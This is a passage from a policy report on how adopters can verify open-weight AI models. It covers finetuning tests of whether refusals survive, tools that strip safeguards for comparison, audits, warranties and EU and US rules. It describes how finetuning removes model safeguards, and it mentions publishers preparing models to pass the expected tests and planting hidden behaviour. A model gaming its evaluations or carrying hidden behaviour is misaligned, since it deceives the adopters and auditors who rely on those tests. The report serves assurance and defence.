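Some of the software already exists. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published by the research organization FAR.AI, is a free set of tests that compares a model with a version that has had its safeguards removed. Its developers tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters and found that the gap in dangerous abilities between the two versions was wider for larger models. A publisher could adapt the toolkit by finetuning the model on harmless data instead of deliberately removing its safeguards.

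A useful report might cover five datasets, including programming and customer support, with both LoRA and full finetuning and three random seeds for each. For a model with 8 billion parameters, those 30 runs would cost about $360 at four hours each and an assumed $3 an hour, though full finetuning and larger models would cost more. Staff time would add to the cost, but the publisher would pay for it only once, and thousands of adopters could use the results.

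Even if refusals survived all 30 runs, the true share of similar finetunes that damage refusals could be almost 10 percent, by the calculation Brackwell used for its refund tests. That figure is too optimistic, because runs on the same dataset tend to give similar results and Brackwell's conversations are not a random sample of public datasets. The report would support a claim such as "refusals survived LoRA finetuning on these five datasets at these learning rates", but not "this model is safe to finetune".

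A dishonest publisher might also prepare its model to behave well after finetuning on the datasets everyone expects. This would be harder if the publisher first released the hash of the final weights and an independent tester then chose some of the datasets, which is the order Liang and colleagues use.

No publisher can honestly promise that a model's safeguards will survive every finetune. According to Casper and colleagues, enough finetuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. The UK AI Security Institute reports that a few minutes of finetuning on a few dozen examples is enough to undo the protection from current tamper-resistance training. It found that removing harmful subjects from the pretraining data was more than ten times as effective against deliberate finetuning as defences added later. Removing data helps when the danger is knowledge a model shouldn't have, but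 a refund assistant needs to know about refunds to refuse improper ones.

Most publishers have not done even that. The Future of Life Institute's review of AI companies (2025) listed no tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight releases including Grok 1, GLM-4.6 and the Qwen3 family.

### Audits and certification

An outside auditor can examine evidence that a publisher won't release to everyone. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but an auditor can also see the training data, earlier checkpoints and internal test results, and question the staff. The UK AI Security Institute considers full-access audits one of the two most important ways to manage the risks of open-weight models, and thinks they should include tests of what the model can do after hostile finetuning.

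The gpt-oss release shows how outside review can work. METR (2025), an independent evaluation group, reviewed OpenAI's methods and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, and METR judged that it had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent ones. The model card also lists the recommendations OpenAI did not adopt, which makes the review more credible because readers can see where OpenAI and METR differed and decide whether the gaps matter to them.

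Few open-weight models get this much attention. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues), published by the research organization RAND in May 2026, proposes ways of evaluating models that account for the particular risks of releasing weights. The study also reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one fulfilled the approaches labeled PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none of them.

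Because of this finding, Brackwell shouldn't assume that a well-known publisher has already done the relevant tests. The finding concerns what publishers evaluated, so it doesn't mean that 36 families are unsafe. Existing practices mostly come from closed models, whose companies control how customers can change them.

Certification would let adopters use an audit's findings without reading the whole report. Brackwell should check that a certificate gives the hash of the exact model and describes what the auditor could see and which tests it ran. It should also find out who paid for the audit. A publisher that chooses and pays its own auditor can hire a different one after a bad result, so the auditor may be tempted to be lenient. An auditor with many clients and a public record of negative findings has more to lose by being lenient.

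Brackwell should also check what a certificate covers. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, for example, sorts models by how much their publishers release. Stanford HAI has adopted its top class, which requires code, tools and either the training data or a thorough account of it that outsiders can audit. A place in that class would be good evidence of disclosure, but it wouldn't show how the model handles refunds. A certificate for the downloaded model also wouldn't cover Brackwell's finetuned version.

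### Warranties and indemnities

Contracts can make a publisher's statement more credible by making it expensive for the publisher if the statement is false, though they don make it any easier to check. In a warranty, the publisher promises that something is true and accepts liability if it isn't. An indemnity covers the adopter's losses if someone sues.

Free downloads usually come with neither. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides the model "as is" and disclaims warranties. According to Cooley, users may lack protection for answers that are harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory, as well as those that infringe copyright. If Brackwell's assistant invented a return period and a customer sued, Brackwell would probably bear the cost alone.

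Brackwell could pay for more protection. Some companies host open-weight models for a fee, and Cooley notes that they may offer contractual protections, support and established security controls. Brackwell would then have to trust the host with its customers' messages. The Apache licence also allows anyone who redistributes the model to offer their own warranty.

Brackwell should read such a contract closely. A host can reasonably promise to run the exact model Brackwell chose, keep messages private and fix security problems in its own software. But the host knows no more than Brackwell about how the publisher trained the model, so the contract may exclude backdoors or anything that happens after a customer's finetuning. A cap on compensation also matters, because a promise to repay no more than a month's fees gives the host little reason to investigate the model.

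A publisher could promise to announce any serious fault it discovered, name the affected versions and say whether finetuned versions were likely to inherit the fault. This promise would be valuable even without compensation. A company that gives away a model has no customer list, so it would need to publish these notices on a public page or mailing list, and sign them so that readers could verify them.

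Withdrawing a model achieves less, because existing copies keep working. The UK AI Security Institute thinks withdrawal can still slow a model's spread, and that releasing a safer replacement can encourage people to switch. Brackwell would also want the publisher to explain the withdrawal, because a missing model page could mean anything from a backdoor to a licensing dispute.

### Duties under European and American rules

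The European Union's AI Act normally requires the publisher of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that build products on it, so that they can understand what the model can and can't do. Cooley reported in August 2026 that publishers of open-source models were exempt from some of these duties but still had to have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

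The exemption doesn't cover models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk, and an open-weight model with a restrictive custom licence may not count as open source. But for many free models, Brackwell has a legal right to less information than it would for a closed one. Brackwell might learn from the public summary what kinds of sources the publisher used, but an auditor couldn't use it to repeat the training.

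An adopter that changes a model enough can legally become a publisher. In guidelines issued in July 2025, the European Commission set an indicative threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original model. An adopter whose modification uses more than that takes on a publisher's duties for the modification. Brackwell's finetune takes hours on one chip, which is far below the threshold.

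The White House has voluntary guidelines for reviewing advanced models, but Cooley cites reports that the guidelines do not apply to open-weight models.

### Publishers' objections

Publishers can reasonably object that assurance is expensive. Few would accept a fivefold increase in the cost of pretraining when adopters can choose a competitor's model for free. Donaghy and colleagues expect to reduce the overhead, partly by computing hashes on the GPUs, but they have shown their method only on a small model. The objection is much weaker for cheaper measures. Attesting a finetuning run adds a few minutes, and a basic finetuning report on a small model costs hundreds of dollars in computing. A publisher that has spent millions on training should be able to afford both.

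The need for secrecy is a stronger objection. A publisher's choice of data may be its main advantage over competitors, and disclosing it can invite copyright claims. Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs let a publisher support some claims without revealing the data. For example, Chantasantitam and colleagues' system can attest to statistics about a private dataset. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement could check the remaining claims. These arrangements protect the publisher better than full disclosure, but fewer people look at the data. An auditor might search it for known problems and not think to check for the brand of kettle that worries Brackwell.

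Publishers also worry about liability. A publisher that gives away a model earns nothing from Brackwell and doesn't control Brackwell's conversations, finetuning settings or refund system. If the publisher had to pay for every mistake made by products built on the model, it might stop releasing weights.

This is a good argument against a general warranty on finished products, but a publisher could still make narrower promises about things it controls. It could warrant that it has named every earlier model it built on, that the published hashes match the model it tested, and that it hasn't knowingly planted hidden behaviour. It could also promise to report serious flaws for a fixed period, such as two years. Brackwell would remain responsible for its own finetuning, and an honest publisher would accept liability mainly for mistakes in its own records.
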